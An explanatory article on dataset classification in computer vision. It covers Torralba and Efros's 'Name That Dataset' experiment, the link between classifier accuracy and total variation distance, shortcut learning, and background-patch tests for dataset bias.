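# Dataset classification: how trained networks recognise which collection an image came from

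## What dataset classification is and what its accuracy measures

Dataset classification is a computer vision task in which a model predicts which dataset a single image came from. A dataset here is a collection of images that researchers assemble to train or test models, such as photographs from Flickr or captioned pictures from a crawl of the web. *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011) introduced the task as a game called "Name That Dataset" and reported that a simple classifier was right 39% of the time on twelve datasets, where guessing would give 8%. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) repeated the game with modern neural networks and far larger datasets, and reported 84.7% accuracy on three datasets, where guessing would give 33.3%.

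The result is interesting because most of these collections were made for the same purpose, to provide varied pictures that represent the visual world at large. Two fair samples of the same world should be impossible to tell apart, so if a classifier can distinguish them, at least one is not a fair sample. In this literature, "dataset bias" means this failure to represent the world, which is different from social bias. Liu and He give the example of a collection of indoor furniture, which is mostly free of social bias but is still a very poor sample of the world. Any regularity that lets a model recognise an image's source is a "signature" of that source, a word that Torralba and Efros already used.

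Dataset classification is ordinary image classification with dataset names as the labels instead of object names. Researchers choose K datasets, take the same number of images from each, label every image with its source and train a classifier on them. They then measure its accuracy on images from the same datasets that were not used in training. The network classifies each image separately, so it cannot use the statistics of a whole batch. Chance level, the accuracy of random guessing, is 1/K. Equal numbers matter because if 90% of the images came from one dataset, a model could reach 90% accuracy by always naming that dataset.

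Accuracy is measured on held-out images because large networks can memorise their training images. Liu and He trained a network to tell apart three random sets of images from the same collection, so there was no difference in source to learn. With few enough images, the network reached 100% accuracy on the training images, but its accuracy on held-out images stayed at about 33%.

Some experiments start from an encoder, a trained network that turns an image into a list of numbers (an embedding) for use in other tasks. Researchers test whether the embedding holds information about the source by freezing the encoder and training only a linear classifier, called a linear probe, on its output. JPEG compression and resizing also recur as routine processing steps. Compression shrinks an image file by discarding fine detail that viewers hardly notice. Resizing computes a new grid of pixels from the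 old one, usually because a network accepts images of only one size.

### The best possible accuracy

Write pᵢ(x) for the probability density of image x in dataset i: loosely, how common images like x are in that dataset. When all K datasets contribute equally, the best strategy is to name the dataset in which x is most common. Averaged over all images, this strategy gives

best accuracy = (1/K) ∫ maxᵢ pᵢ(x) dx

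*Exact upper and lower bounds on the misclassification probability* (Pinelis, 2017) proves a general version, for classes of any size, and shows that no classifier can do better. If all the datasets have the same distribution, the maximum is that common density, the integral is 1 and the best accuracy is 1/K. If no image could have come from more than one dataset, the integral is K and the best accuracy is 100%.

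With two datasets, P and Q, the formula reduces to the total variation distance (TV), a standard measure of how far two distributions differ. TV is the largest gap, over all sets of possible images, between the share of P that falls in the set and the share of Q that does. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Michel and Näf (2020), in *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance*, describe it as the fraction of P's probability mass that would have to change to make P indistinguishable from Q.

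TV also equals half the integral of |p(x) − q(x)|, and that gives the link to accuracy. The larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half their difference, so max(p, q) = (p + q)/2 + |p − q|/2. Over all images the first term integrates to 1 and the second to TV. Hence

best accuracy = (1 + TV)/2

A real classifier is rarely the best possible one, but its accuracy still gives a lower bound on TV. Let S be the set of images the classifier labels "P". It is right on the part of P inside S and the part of Q outside S, so its accuracy is ½[P(S) + 1 − Q(S)], or ½ + ½[P(S) − Q(S)]. Since P(S) − Q(S) cannot exceed TV, TV is at least twice the classifier's margin over 50%. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) state the bound in this form in *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* and use it to check whether two sets of road tests exposed a self-driving car to comparable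 traffic.

The bound applies to the classifier's true accuracy over every image the datasets could supply. A held-out score only estimates that accuracy, so Michel and Näf subtract a margin for sampling error. The resulting figure has at most a chosen small probability of exceeding the true TV. Because accuracy gives only a lower bound on TV, a poor score may be due to similar datasets or a weak classifier.

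With three or more datasets, no single distance determines the best possible accuracy, but Pinelis derives limits on it from the distances between all the pairs. His bound implies that a three-way accuracy of 84.7% requires an average TV between pairs of at least 0.77, which is large for collections that people find hard to tell apart.

### Classifier two-sample tests

Statisticians call the two-dataset version of this procedure a classifier two-sample test. It addresses the old problem of deciding whether two samples came from the same distribution. Classical tests such as the t-test compare one number per example and do not carry over well to images. In *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) described the alternative and traced it to work by Jerome Friedman in 2003. The tester labels one sample 0 and the other 1, shuffles and splits the pool, trains a classifier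 on one part, and measures its accuracy on the other. The tester then computes how likely an accuracy that high would be if the two distributions were identical.

That last step is simple because, if the distributions are identical, each held-out answer is a coin toss. With n held-out examples, the accuracy is approximately normal around ½, with variance 1/(4n). For 10,000 examples the standard deviation is half a percentage point, so an accuracy of 51% is two standard deviations above chance.

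Lopez-Paz and Oquab also give a formula for the power of the test, the probability that it detects a difference that exists. For a classifier whose true accuracy is 52%, the formula gives a detection rate of about 35% with 1,000 held-out examples and about 99% with 10,000, at the usual 5% significance level, even though the difference between the distributions is the same. Michel and Näf repeat Friedman's warning that two real samples almost never share exactly the same distribution, so with enough data and a flexible enough classifier the test will always detect a difference. A statistically significant result is therefore almost certain for image collections with millions of members, and the useful information is how high the accuracy is.

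Two samples can differ even when a classifier's accuracy at telling them apart is at chance level. Michel and Näf simulated two samples that differed only in that 1% of the second came from a shifted distribution. A random forest, a standard classifier built from many decision trees, scored 49.9% when it labelled an example "second sample" at any estimated probability above 0.5. When they raised the cutoff to 0.7, overall accuracy hardly changed, but the classifier gave that label to 75 of 10,000 examples from the second sample and only 13 of 10,000 from the first, a difference very unlikely to be due to luck (p = 0.0009). *Conformal C2ST* (2025) builds on a similar observation. Its test gives valid p-values for any classifier, however weak, and its power depends on how well the classifier ranks the examples, not on how many it labels correctly.

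Such a test may also show where two distributions differ, but this is less settled. Lopez-Paz and Oquab count it among the test's advantages, because one can inspect the examples the classifier labelled most confidently or the features it weighted most heavily. This works well for a linear model with named features, but much less well for a deep network that takes pixels as input. Liu and He trained many such networks and concluded that the concrete forms of the bias "remain largely unclear".

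### An example with image width

Suppose that 90% of the images in dataset A are wider than 500 pixels, while 30% of those in dataset B are. The datasets are otherwise identical, including in what their pictures show. A rule that assigns images wider than 500 pixels to A and all others to B is right on 90% of A and 70% of B, so its accuracy is (0.9 + 0.7)/2 = 80%. No classifier can do better, because the highest possible accuracy is (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the datasets. They differ only in their share of wide images, so TV is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 and the limit is (1 + 0.6)/2 = 80%.

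If the two datasets instead have identical image widths, but 90% of A and 30% of B show outdoor scenes, the best possible accuracy is again 80%. The score shows that the datasets differ and the minimum amount by which they differ, but a difference in file handling can produce the same score as a difference in what people photographed.

Real datasets differ in several ways at once, and the contributions do not add up. Return to the first version, and let people appear in 60% of A and 40% of B, independently of width. A classifier that saw only whether people were present would score 60%. One that sees both cues faces four kinds of image:

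| Kind of image | Share of A | Share of B | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide, with people | 54% | 12% | A |
| Wide, without people | 36% | 18% | A |
| Narrow, with people | 6% | 28% | B |
| Narrow, without people | 4% | 42% | B |

The best answers are right (54 + 36 + 28 + 42)/2 = 80% of the time, the same as with width alone, so the real difference in content does not improve accuracy. An experimenter who erased every person from these images would see no drop in accuracy and might wrongly conclude that the datasets do not differ in that respect.

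*What Are We Really Measuring?* (Saleknia and Sabokrou, 2026) divides an image into a semantic part, which covers what the picture shows, and a nuisance part, which covers everything that capture, compression and resizing contributed. The best classifier uses both. A measure of semantic difference would have to use the semantic part alone, but nobody can observe that part separately. Michel and Näf showed that discarding information never increases TV, so with two datasets, accuracy from content alone cannot exceed the best accuracy from the full image. It may be almost as high or no better than chance. Image width is a realistic example because Saleknia and Sabokrou found clearly different distributions of image size in the three collections behind the 84.7% result.

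### Signatures and shortcuts

Held-out accuracy shows only whether a classifier can tell the datasets apart. It doesn't show which properties of the images make this possible, or whether the difference matters to a model trained for another purpose. To find the properties responsible, researchers have to alter the images and train the classifier again, as Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) did in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*. Measuring the effect on other tasks requires a different kind of test, such as the one by Torralba and Efros, who trained models to find cars and people in one dataset and tried them on the others.

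A signature can become a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not where the model is used. Suppose that a developer trains a model to distinguish cats from dogs, and that every cat picture comes from dataset A above and every dog picture from B. Width now predicts the animal, and the rule "wide means cat" is right on 80% of the training data. If the model is then used on pictures with the same mix of widths as A, the rule is right on 90% of the cats and 10% of the dogs. With equal numbers of each, that is 50% overall, no better than chance. If the developer had instead taken half of the cats and half of the dogs from each dataset, 60% of the pictures of each animal would have been wide, and width would not have predicted the animal. A dataset classifier would still score 80%, because the signature would still be there.

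*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) formally defines shortcut learning as a model's reliance on a spurious feature of its input rather than a core one. In training, the spurious feature carries information about the label that the core feature lacks, but in deployment it carries none. This definition separates the existence of a spurious feature from the model's use of it, and dataset classification can only establish that the feature exists. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field has not agreed on a definition.

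This definition is also somewhat narrow. If the animal is plainly visible in every training picture, width adds no information beyond the core feature, so it would not count as spurious under this definition, even though a network might still use it. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separates a feature's predictivity from its availability, which is roughly how easily a network can pick it up, and reports that availability can outweigh predictivity. On natural images, common vision networks relied on non-core features more than the statistics of the data justified. An easily detected signature is therefore a risk even when every image contains a better cue.

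## The 2011 experiment: a linear classifier tells twelve datasets apart

In 2011, computer vision researchers used image datasets to train object recognition programs and to compare them. A team trained its program on one part of a dataset, tested it on another part and published the score. If the dataset was a fair sample of the visual world, a good score meant the program would also work on other pictures. Torralba and Efros suspected that a good score often meant only that the program worked on that dataset.

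### Why researchers built each dataset

"Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias" describes each new dataset as a reaction to the faults of earlier ones. COIL-100 shows a hundred household objects on a black background. Corel's professional stock photographs and the 15 Scenes dataset added complex backgrounds. Caltech-101's creators wanted less professional pictures than Corel's, so they found images of 101 kinds of object through Google and cleaned the results by hand. Most of those images have a single object in the middle, so MSRC and LabelMe, which researchers collected themselves, contain scenes with many objects. PASCAL VOC, a yearly competition, was a response to lax standards of training and testing.

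The last group, Tiny Images, ImageNet and SUN09, was a response to the small size of earlier datasets. Caltech-101 has 9,146 images, while Torralba, Fergus and Freeman, in *80 million tiny images*, gathered 79,302,017 from the web and stored each at only 32 × 32 pixels. The remaining two of the twelve datasets are Caltech-256, a larger successor to Caltech-101, and UIUC, a set of car pictures.

Researchers had already criticised these datasets. In 2006 Ponce, Berg and colleagues pointed out in *Dataset Issues in Object Recognition* that the UIUC cars all appear from the side and that most Caltech-101 objects have the same size and pose within their class. Co-author Torralba averaged the Caltech-101 pictures in each class into one image, and many of the averages were still recognisable. If the objects had varied much in position and pose, the averages would have been nearly uniform grey. Accuracy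 on Caltech-101 had risen from 17% in 2004 to about 60% in 2006, but Ponce and colleagues doubted that this showed progress in recognising objects, because the three best methods used quite different models and researchers had had time to tune their programs to the dataset.

### The game and its result

Torralba and Efros drew 1,000 random images from the training portion of each of the twelve datasets and trained a classifier to predict which dataset an image came from. They tested it on 300 random images from each test set and repeated the procedure 20 times.

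Their classifier worked on a descriptor, a list of numbers that a hand-designed procedure computes from the image, rather than directly on pixels as a modern network does. They tried four descriptors, two of which were thumbnails of 32 × 32 pixels, one in greyscale (1,024 numbers) and one in colour (3,072). A thumbnail keeps the rough layout of light and colour but loses nearly all fine detail.

Another was gist, which is designed to summarise a scene without recognising any object in it. Oliva and Torralba presented it in *Modeling the shape of the scene* (2001). Their code applies filters that respond to edges in eight directions and at four scales, then averages each filter's response within each cell of a 4 × 4 grid. That gives 8 × 4 × 16 = 512 numbers. A view of the sea produces strong responses to horizontal edges near the horizon, and a street of tall buildings produces strong responses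 to vertical edges.

The remaining descriptor was a bag of visual words based on histograms of oriented gradients (HOG). A HOG records how strongly the brightness of a small patch changes in each direction. A clustering program sorts patches from many images into a set of typical patterns, the "visual words", and the descriptor counts how often each word occurs in an image. *SUN Database* (Xiao, Hays and colleagues, 2010) used a version with 300 words and a patch every 8 pixels.

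The classifier was a linear support vector machine. It multiplies each number in the descriptor by a weight and adds up the results. Training chooses weights that leave as wide a gap as possible between two classes. The experiment used twelve such classifiers, each separating one dataset from the other eleven, according to slides from the authors' talk that the University of Washington's *CSE 590V* (2011) seminar used. The usual rule assigns an image to the dataset whose classifier returns the highest score.

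The best of the four descriptors classified 39% of images correctly, against 8% for guessing. Torralba and Efros found that accuracy was still rising at 1,000 training images per dataset, the most they used, so even this simple method could have scored higher with more images.

They also published a confusion matrix, a table that shows how often the classifier gave each answer for the images of each dataset. Correct answers stood out along its diagonal. The classifier tended to confuse datasets of whole scenes with each other and datasets of single objects with each other, and it mixed up Caltech-101 and Caltech-256 in particular. The exceptions to this pattern were UIUC, whose test images are of a different kind from its training images, and COIL-100, which comes from a laboratory.

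COIL-100's black backgrounds make it easy to recognise, but that alone cannot explain the classifier's 39% average accuracy. Even if the classifier had recognised every COIL-100 image, it would have needed about 33% accuracy on the other eleven datasets to reach that average.

People also did well, with most members of Torralba's and Efros's laboratories getting more than 75% right. When the two ran the game at their poster at the conference where the paper appeared, Lana Lazebnik won with a perfect score. These scores are not comparable with the classifier's 39%, because the players were experts who knew the datasets. They also saw three images from each dataset together, which Torralba and Efros had picked as the most distinctive according to the classifier, whereas the classifier judged random images one at a time.

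### Cropped cars

The classifier may have succeeded because the datasets had different goals. Some contain city streets and others landscapes, and some show a whole scene where others show one object. Torralba and Efros therefore repeated the test on cars alone. They used five datasets that came with boxes drawn around the cars (PASCAL, ImageNet, SUN09, LabelMe and Caltech-101) and cropped the images to those boxes, which removed most of the surroundings. The classifier still identified the right dataset for 61% of the crops, compared with 20% for guessing.

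The most recognisable crops show some of the reasons. Cars from Caltech-101 were seen from the side, ImageNet's were often racing cars, and PASCAL's were shown from unusual angles. SUN09 and LabelMe cars looked alike, except that small objects often partly hid the LabelMe cars. The crops also differed in sharpness. A car that fills a Caltech-101 picture has far more pixels than a distant car in a LabelMe street scene, so the distant car is blurrier when both are scaled to the same size.

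### Training on one dataset and testing on another

To find out whether the differences matter for recognising objects, Torralba and Efros took six datasets with labelled cars and people, trained a model on each one and tested it on all six. They did this for classification, where the model decides whether an image contains the object, and for detection, where it must also locate the object. They used standard methods for both tasks, pairing visual words with a non-linear support vector machine for classification and HOG with a linear one for detection. Every classification model had 500 training images with the object and 2,000 without it, so differences in dataset size did not affect the results.

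The score is average precision (AP). The model ranks all the test images by its confidence score for whether they contain a car. For each image that does contain one, we calculate the share of images ranked up to that point that contain a car, and AP is the average of these shares. A perfect ranking scores 100%. The classification tests had 50 images with the object and 1,000 without, so a random ranking would score about 5%.

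For cars, the average AP was 53.4% when a model was trained and tested on the same dataset, and 27.5% when it was tested on the others. The table gives the classification results for each training dataset.

| Trained on | Car, home dataset | Car, other datasets | Person, home dataset | Person, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 28.2% | 19.8% | 16.1% | 12.8% |
| LabelMe | 34.0% | 24.5% | 26.6% | 11.5% |
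| PASCAL | 35.2% | 32.6% | 20.7% | 27.1% |
| ImageNet | 57.4% | 34.4% | 20.7% | 33.9% |
| Caltech-101 | 96.9% | 26.7% | 99.6% | 25.0% |
| MSRC | 68.4% | 26.8% | 78.4% | 29.8% |
| Average | 53.4% | 27.5% | 43.7% | 23.4% |

Detection also fell, from 72.4% to 44.8% for cars and from 71.1% to 45.6% for people. (The paper reports the drop for car detection as 48%, but its averages give 38%.) Torralba and Efros remark that a loss the size of the one in car classification would move the winner of the PASCAL competition to near the bottom. In one of their examples, a car classifier trained on MSRC could find cars only in MSRC.

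PASCAL and ImageNet seem to be exceptions, because their "person" classifiers scored higher on average on the other datasets than on their own. This happened because two of the other test sets, Caltech-101 and MSRC, were very easy. The ImageNet classifier scored 76.7% on Caltech-101 and 61.0% on MSRC, but only 8.9% to 11.8% on SUN09, LabelMe and PASCAL, compared with 20.7% on ImageNet itself. The PASCAL classifier shows the same pattern.

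A fairer comparison holds the test set fixed and varies the training data. There are 24 such comparisons across the two objects and two tasks, and the model trained on the same dataset as the test set came first in 20. In the other four it lost by less than two percentage points, which means little with so few positive test examples. Models trained on PASCAL and ImageNet generalised better than the rest in most of the tests, and Torralba and Efros took this as a sign that newer datasets were improving. They thought Caltech-101 should have been retired long before.

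### The four causes

Torralba and Efros were surprised by the size of the drop, since most of the datasets came from the same source, the internet. They suggested four likely causes.

Selection bias occurs when a dataset overrepresents certain kinds of picture, such as street scenes, nature scenes or whatever a keyword search returns. The slides illustrate it with Paris, which looks quite different on Flickr than in Google Street View because people photograph what they visit on holiday. To reduce this bias, the paper recommends collecting images from several search engines in several countries or, better, starting with a large unlabelled collection and paying workers to label it.

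Capture bias comes from photographers' habits. They tend to put the object in the centre, and when Torralba and Efros searched Google for "mug", almost all the mugs had their handles on the right. Mirroring, shifting and cropping the training images can remove some of this bias. *SNAP* (2025) examined 13 common datasets, including PASCAL VOC 2007 and ImageNet, and also reported significant capture bias in the settings that cameras store with their photographs. In one of the datasets, only about half of the images had these settings stored.

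Label bias, or category bias, arises because categories are vaguely defined. One person labels a patch of ground "grass" and another labels it "lawn", so a model that learned one convention scores lower when tested on the other. The paper does not test this cause or propose a remedy.

Negative set bias concerns the pictures without the object. A car detector learns partly from examples of what is not a car, and a dataset can contain only a tiny sample of everything that isn't one. Torralba and Efros thought this cause had received the least attention, and it is the only one they isolated in an experiment. They trained a detector on each dataset as before and tested it on that dataset's own cars, but drew the test negatives from all six datasets combined. They kept the number of negatives the same, so chance performance did not change.

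Car detection fell from 67.6% to 53.8% on SUN09, from 62.4% to 51.3% on LabelMe and from 56.3% to 47.1% on PASCAL. Detectors from these datasets were mistaking unfamiliar things for cars. ImageNet's score rose from 60.5% to 65.2%, which the paper attributes to the variety of its own negatives. Caltech-101 stayed at 97.7%, probably because its cars are too easy to find. The paper gives the same explanation for MSRC, although its score fell from 74.5% to 70.0%. Averaged over the six datasets, the relative loss was 8% for cars and 9% for people. When detectors were tested on a different dataset, the losses were 38% and 36%, so unfamiliar negatives probably explain only a small part of that drop.

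A dataset may also have too few negative examples to teach a model which part of the picture matters. Almost every photograph of a boat has water in it, so a classifier can succeed by recognising water unless its training set also includes many rivers and lakes without boats. Torralba and Efros could not test this because they would have needed a huge number of labelled negatives. Ponce and colleagues had already reported a related result for the 2005 PASCAL competition, where a classifier given only the background could often identify the object in images from the easier of the two test sets.

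The paper's general advice was to run every new dataset through these tests before release. Others later used dataset classification for this purpose, and Saleknia and Sabokrou list examples with licence plates, pictures of emotions and 15 collections of brain scans.

### What an image is worth on another dataset

If images from elsewhere are less useful, a developer will want to know how much less. Torralba and Efros measured how car detection improved as they added training examples, from the home dataset or from another one. Let α be the value of a borrowed example. It satisfies

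AP with n home examples = AP with n/α borrowed examples

For a car detector tested on PASCAL, one LabelMe training example was worth 0.26 of a PASCAL example, so matching PASCAL's 1,250 cars would take about 1,250/0.26 ≈ 4,800 LabelMe cars. Average precision rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of examples, so Torralba and Efros estimated that gaining perhaps ten points on PASCAL would take ten times as much data, or about 50,000 LabelMe cars.

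A training example from another dataset was always worth less than one from the dataset being tested. The values ranged from 0.91, for SUN09 cars on LabelMe, down to zero, and no other dataset's cars had any value on Caltech-101. The values also differed by direction, with a PASCAL car worth 0.88 on ImageNet but an ImageNet car worth only 0.40 on PASCAL. Torralba and Efros described the value of such data for real applications as "better than nothing, but not by much".

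These exchange rates hold for one object and one detector, and they depend on a single α fitting the whole curve, from a few examples to many. But *Undoing the Damage of Dataset Bias* (Khosla, Zhou and colleagues, 2012), a later paper by some of the same people, supports the general point. They trained one car classifier on four datasets combined and compared it with four classifiers, each trained only on its home dataset. The combined classifier had more data but did worse, with an average AP of 69.9% against 74.3%.

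### What the design could not separate

At least three kinds of difference contributed to the 39%, and the experiment gives no way to measure them separately.

One reason is that the datasets were made for different purposes. A collection of landscapes and a collection of single objects would be easy to tell apart even if each were a perfect sample of what its makers wanted. The groups in the confusion matrix suggest that this accounted for part of the result. The test on cropped cars reduced this problem but did not remove it, because a dataset for object recognition will have larger and clearer cars than a dataset of street scenes. When Liu and He repeated the game, they chose only large, general collections that researchers use to train all-purpose models, so differences in purpose would matter less.

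Another is content, meaning which objects appear, from what angle and in what surroundings. The racing cars and side views are direct evidence that content mattered, and Khosla and colleagues added more. Their model treats each dataset's car classifier as the sum of weights shared by all datasets and a "bias vector" specific to that dataset. They used only the bias vectors to guess the source of 360 car pictures, 90 from each of four datasets. Although they had not trained the vectors for this task, the average precision was 73% for Caltech-101, 59% for SUN09, 57% for PASCAL and 37% for LabelMe. Random ranking would give about 25%. The vector for SUN09 put most weight on the area of the sky, and the one for Caltech-101 on the centre of the picture.

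Such a map shows where in the image the evidence lies, but not whether that evidence is the presence of sky or the texture of the pixels there. Texture belongs to the third kind of difference, the low-level signatures left by cameras, compression and resizing. The twelve datasets differed in file handling. Tiny Images stored everything at 32 × 32 pixels, while for SUN, Xiao and colleagues kept only colour images of at least 200 × 200 pixels and discarded blurry and noisy ones. Torralba and Efros do not discuss compression or image size as possible cues, and none of their four causes covers what happens to a picture after it is taken. They also did not run the simple check of converting the images to a common format and size and repeating the test. Later researchers investigated the question differently, by training classifiers on patches of blank background.

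The cross-dataset test does not settle the question either, because the paper does not show that the object models relied on the same regularities the classifier used to identify the datasets. A car detector trained only on side views will miss cars photographed from the front, even if it has learned nothing about how Caltech-101 stored its files.

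## Background patches, deep features and replicated datasets before 2024

Three years before "Name That Dataset", *Evaluation of Face Datasets as Tools for Assessing the Performance* (Shamir, 2008) tested whether face datasets contain cues unrelated to faces. Shamir cut a small piece of background from every photograph and trained a classifier to identify the person from that piece alone. If everyone sat in front of the same blank wall, the classifier should do no better than chance.

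All the images in this task come from one dataset and the labels are people, so it is not dataset classification. But it isolates low-level cues better than the 2011 game did, because the patches contain no faces and the pictures in a dataset share a purpose and an origin. The pictures can still come from different sessions. If a photographer takes all the pictures of one person in a single session, that day's lighting and the state of the camera affect the whole image, including the wall behind the person. The classifier may then be recognising each session as a separate source.

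### Faces without faces

Shamir's program computed 2,633 numbers describing each patch's texture, edges and brightness. It gave more weight to the numbers that best separated the people in the training images, then assigned each test patch to the person with the most similar training patches. The accuracies are averages over 50 random splits of the data.

| Dataset | People | Patch size in pixels | Chance | Accuracy |
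|---|---|---|---|---|
| JAFFE | 10 | 25 × 200 | 10% | 94% |
| Indian Face Dataset, women | 22 | 42 × 80 | 4.5% | 73% |
| Indian Face Dataset, men | 39 | 42 × 80 | 2.6% | 58% |
| Yale B | 10 | 100 × 300 | 10% | 99% |
| Essex | 100 | 42 × 100 | 1% | 97% |
| ORL | 40 | 20 × 20 | 2.5% | 79% |
| Color FERET | 994 | 100 × 100 | 0.1% | 13.5% |

JAFFE and the Indian dataset provide the best evidence because their patches look blank. The ORL patches usually include some clothing, and each person in Essex appears against a different background by design. Yale B's background is full of recognisable objects, although it seems to be the same for everyone.

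Shamir suggested correcting a face recognition score by subtracting the part of the background accuracy that exceeds chance:

corrected accuracy = C − (B − 1/N)

Here C is the accuracy on faces, B the accuracy on backgrounds and N the number of people. A method that scored 100% on JAFFE would drop to 100 − (94 − 10) = 16%. This adjustment is too harsh, because a program that actually recognised every face would also get 16%.

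### Patches from object datasets

Model and Shamir (2015), in *Comparison of dataset bias in object recognition benchmarks*, extended the test to nine datasets of objects and scenes. They cut a 20 × 20 pixel square from the centre of each image and trained a similar classifier to name the object or scene.

| Dataset | Chance | Accuracy on centre patches |
|---|---|---|
| COIL-20 | 5% | 81.1% |
| COIL-100 | 1% | 70.6% |
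| NEC Animals | 1.7% | 33.7% |
| Fifteen Scenes | 6.7% | 27.5% |
| MSRCORID | 5% | 21.6% |
| PASCAL | 5.3% | 7.6% |
| SUN2012 | 2.6% | 7.2% |
| Caltech-101 | 1% | 4.5% |
| ImageNet | 0.15% | 0.69% |

The first three datasets were photographed under controlled conditions, and they have by far the highest accuracies relative to chance. Model and Shamir attribute this to artifacts such as small changes in lighting or camera sensor temperature between one object's session and the next.

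For the two COIL datasets, a simpler explanation is that a classifier can match an object's shade or texture without any artifact. Each class is one object photographed from many angles, and the datasets' makers removed the background, so a patch from the centre will usually show the object's surface. Model and Shamir chose patches in which a person could not recognise the object, but such patches can still contain part of it.

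NEC Animals allowed a cleaner test because its images still have their standard background. When Model and Shamir took the patch from the bottom right corner, which contained no animal, accuracy was again about 33.7%. With corner patches of 200 × 200 pixels, accuracy rose to 45.5%. These patches all look alike, so this is good evidence of a signature that does not depend on the object.

Model and Shamir also tested whether the cues carry over between datasets. They trained a classifier to separate cars from animals using patches from one of four datasets (Caltech-101, MSRCORID, SUN2012 and PASCAL), then tested it on patches from all four. Accuracy was 63% to 73% on the dataset it was trained on and 48% to 52% on the others, where guessing gives 50%, so what the classifier had learned was specific to its dataset. Model and Shamir conclude that the patches contain no information about the objects.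 This goes a little further than the result allows, because object detectors trained on whole images also lose much of their accuracy on other datasets, and they certainly use content.

### Scrambled and filtered images

Neural networks also pick up these cues. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (Erukude, Joshi and Shamir, 2024) describes a 2021 study by Dhar and Shamir in which a convolutional network identified the person in Yale B images from 20 × 20 background patches with 87.8% accuracy, compared with 3.6% for guessing. On Kvasir, a set of endoscopy images, corner patches gave 30.8% accuracy, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

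Many images have no blank background to cut out. *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms* (Erukude, 2024), a master's thesis supervised by Shamir, tests two alternatives on six datasets. The first shuffles square tiles of the image, which destroys the shapes of objects. With tiles of one pixel, nothing remains of the original arrangement. The second applies a standard filter to the whole image, such as a wavelet transform, which separates the coarse layout from fine horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail. Erukude trained a VGG16 network on each version.

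| Dataset | Chance | Whole image | Corner patch | Shuffled pixels | Shuffled 16-pixel tiles | Wavelet transform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | 10% | 59% | 17% | 10% | 28.4% | 50% |
| Natural Images | 14.3% | 85% | 27.6% | 40.5% | 36.3% | 72.8% |
| CT scans | 25% | 70% | 44% | 38% | 44% | 69% |
| COIL-20 | 5% | 100% | 27.8% | 20% | 13% | 100% |
| Yale Faces | 6.7% | 70% | 17.7% | 18.8% | 9% | 80% |
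| Caltech 20 | 5% | 36.6% | 12.7% | 11.6% | 14.1% | 35% |

Erukude takes the above-chance scores on shuffled images as a sign of hidden bias, but this does not follow, because shuffling moves the pixels without changing their values. The network can still learn from content, for example that pictures of aeroplanes contain a lot of blue. Larger tiles also preserve patches of fur, metal or foliage. The test shows that the network does not need shapes, but not whether it uses a low-level signature or the scene's own colour and texture.

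After a wavelet transform, accuracy fell on Imagenette and Natural Images, whose pictures come from many sources, but stayed about level or rose on the CT scans, COIL-20 and Yale Faces, where earlier studies had found bias. Erukude and colleagues therefore propose the transform as a test for bias. If accuracy does not fall, the network may be relying on traces of how the images were made. A median filter, which smooths an image by replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbours, gave a similar but weaker pattern. A Fourier transform, which maps an image's frequencies, lowered accuracy on all six datasets, so it could not serve as such a test.

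Six datasets are too few to establish such a rule. Accuracy on COIL-20 was already 100%, so it could not rise, and the ten-point gain on Yale Faces amounts to nine pictures in a test set of 90. The corner patches should have shown the effect most clearly, but on Yale Faces their accuracy fell slightly after the transform, from 17.7% to 16%. Varied photographs are also harder to classify than single objects on a plain background, so any loss of detail might lower accuracy on them more, with or without a hidden signature.

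### One shared model and a correction for each dataset

Shamir tested for bias within a dataset. Khosla and colleagues wanted to train a detector on several biased datasets and have it work on other data. Their model has weights w, which all datasets share, and a bias vector Δᵢ, which is the correction for dataset i. They called w the "visual world" weights because they hoped these would approximate a model trained on an unbiased sample of the world.

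Training finds the w and Δᵢ that minimise

½‖w‖² + (λ/2) Σᵢ ‖Δᵢ‖² + C₁ Σ loss(w) + C₂ Σ loss(w + Δᵢ)

The last two sums run over all training images. For an image with descriptor x and label y (+1 if it contains the object, −1 if not), the loss of a weight vector v is max(0, 1 − y v·x). The loss is zero when the classifier is right by a margin of at least 1, and it grows as the answer gets worse.

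The C₁ term penalises errors that the shared weights make on any dataset when used without corrections. Earlier methods with a similar structure had no such term, because their designers only wanted good results on the original tasks. The C₂ term penalises each corrected classifier's errors on its own dataset only. The number λ controls how strongly corrections are penalised. If it is very large, the corrections shrink to zero and all datasets share one classifier, and if it is zero, each dataset can have whatever classifier suits it best.

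The car classifier corrected for Caltech-101 gave higher scores to cars seen from the side, the one for SUN09 to cars seen from the front or back, and the one for LabelMe to cars seen at an angle of about 45 degrees. If the method works, the corrections capture these differences in viewpoint and w captures what the cars have in common.

An ordinary car classifier trained on four datasets together had an average precision of 69.9%, against 74.3% for separate classifiers. The shared weights scored 70.9%, and the corrected classifiers averaged 74.2% on their own datasets. The harder test was on a dataset left out of training. Averaged over five kinds of object, the shared weights beat the ordinary classifier by 2.8% at deciding whether an object was present and by 0.7% at locating it.

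These gains are small, and they depend on the assumption that a dataset's bias can be added to or subtracted from a weight vector, given descriptors rich enough to represent it. Khosla and colleagues used hand-designed descriptors, which neural networks soon replaced.

### Features from a trained network

In 2012 a convolutional network won the ImageNet competition by a wide margin. Researchers soon found that they could feed other images into such a network and use the activity of one of its last layers as a descriptor for almost any task. Some early results suggested that these features also solved the problem of moving between datasets.

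Tommasi, Patricia and colleagues (2015) checked this on twelve datasets in *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias*, using a collection that Tommasi, Tuytelaars and Caputo (2014) had assembled in *A Testbed for Cross-Dataset Analysis*. The network features, called DeCAF, were 4,096 numbers from the sixth or seventh layer of a network trained to recognise ImageNet's objects. They compared these with a bag of 1,000 visual words, similar to the descriptors of 2011.

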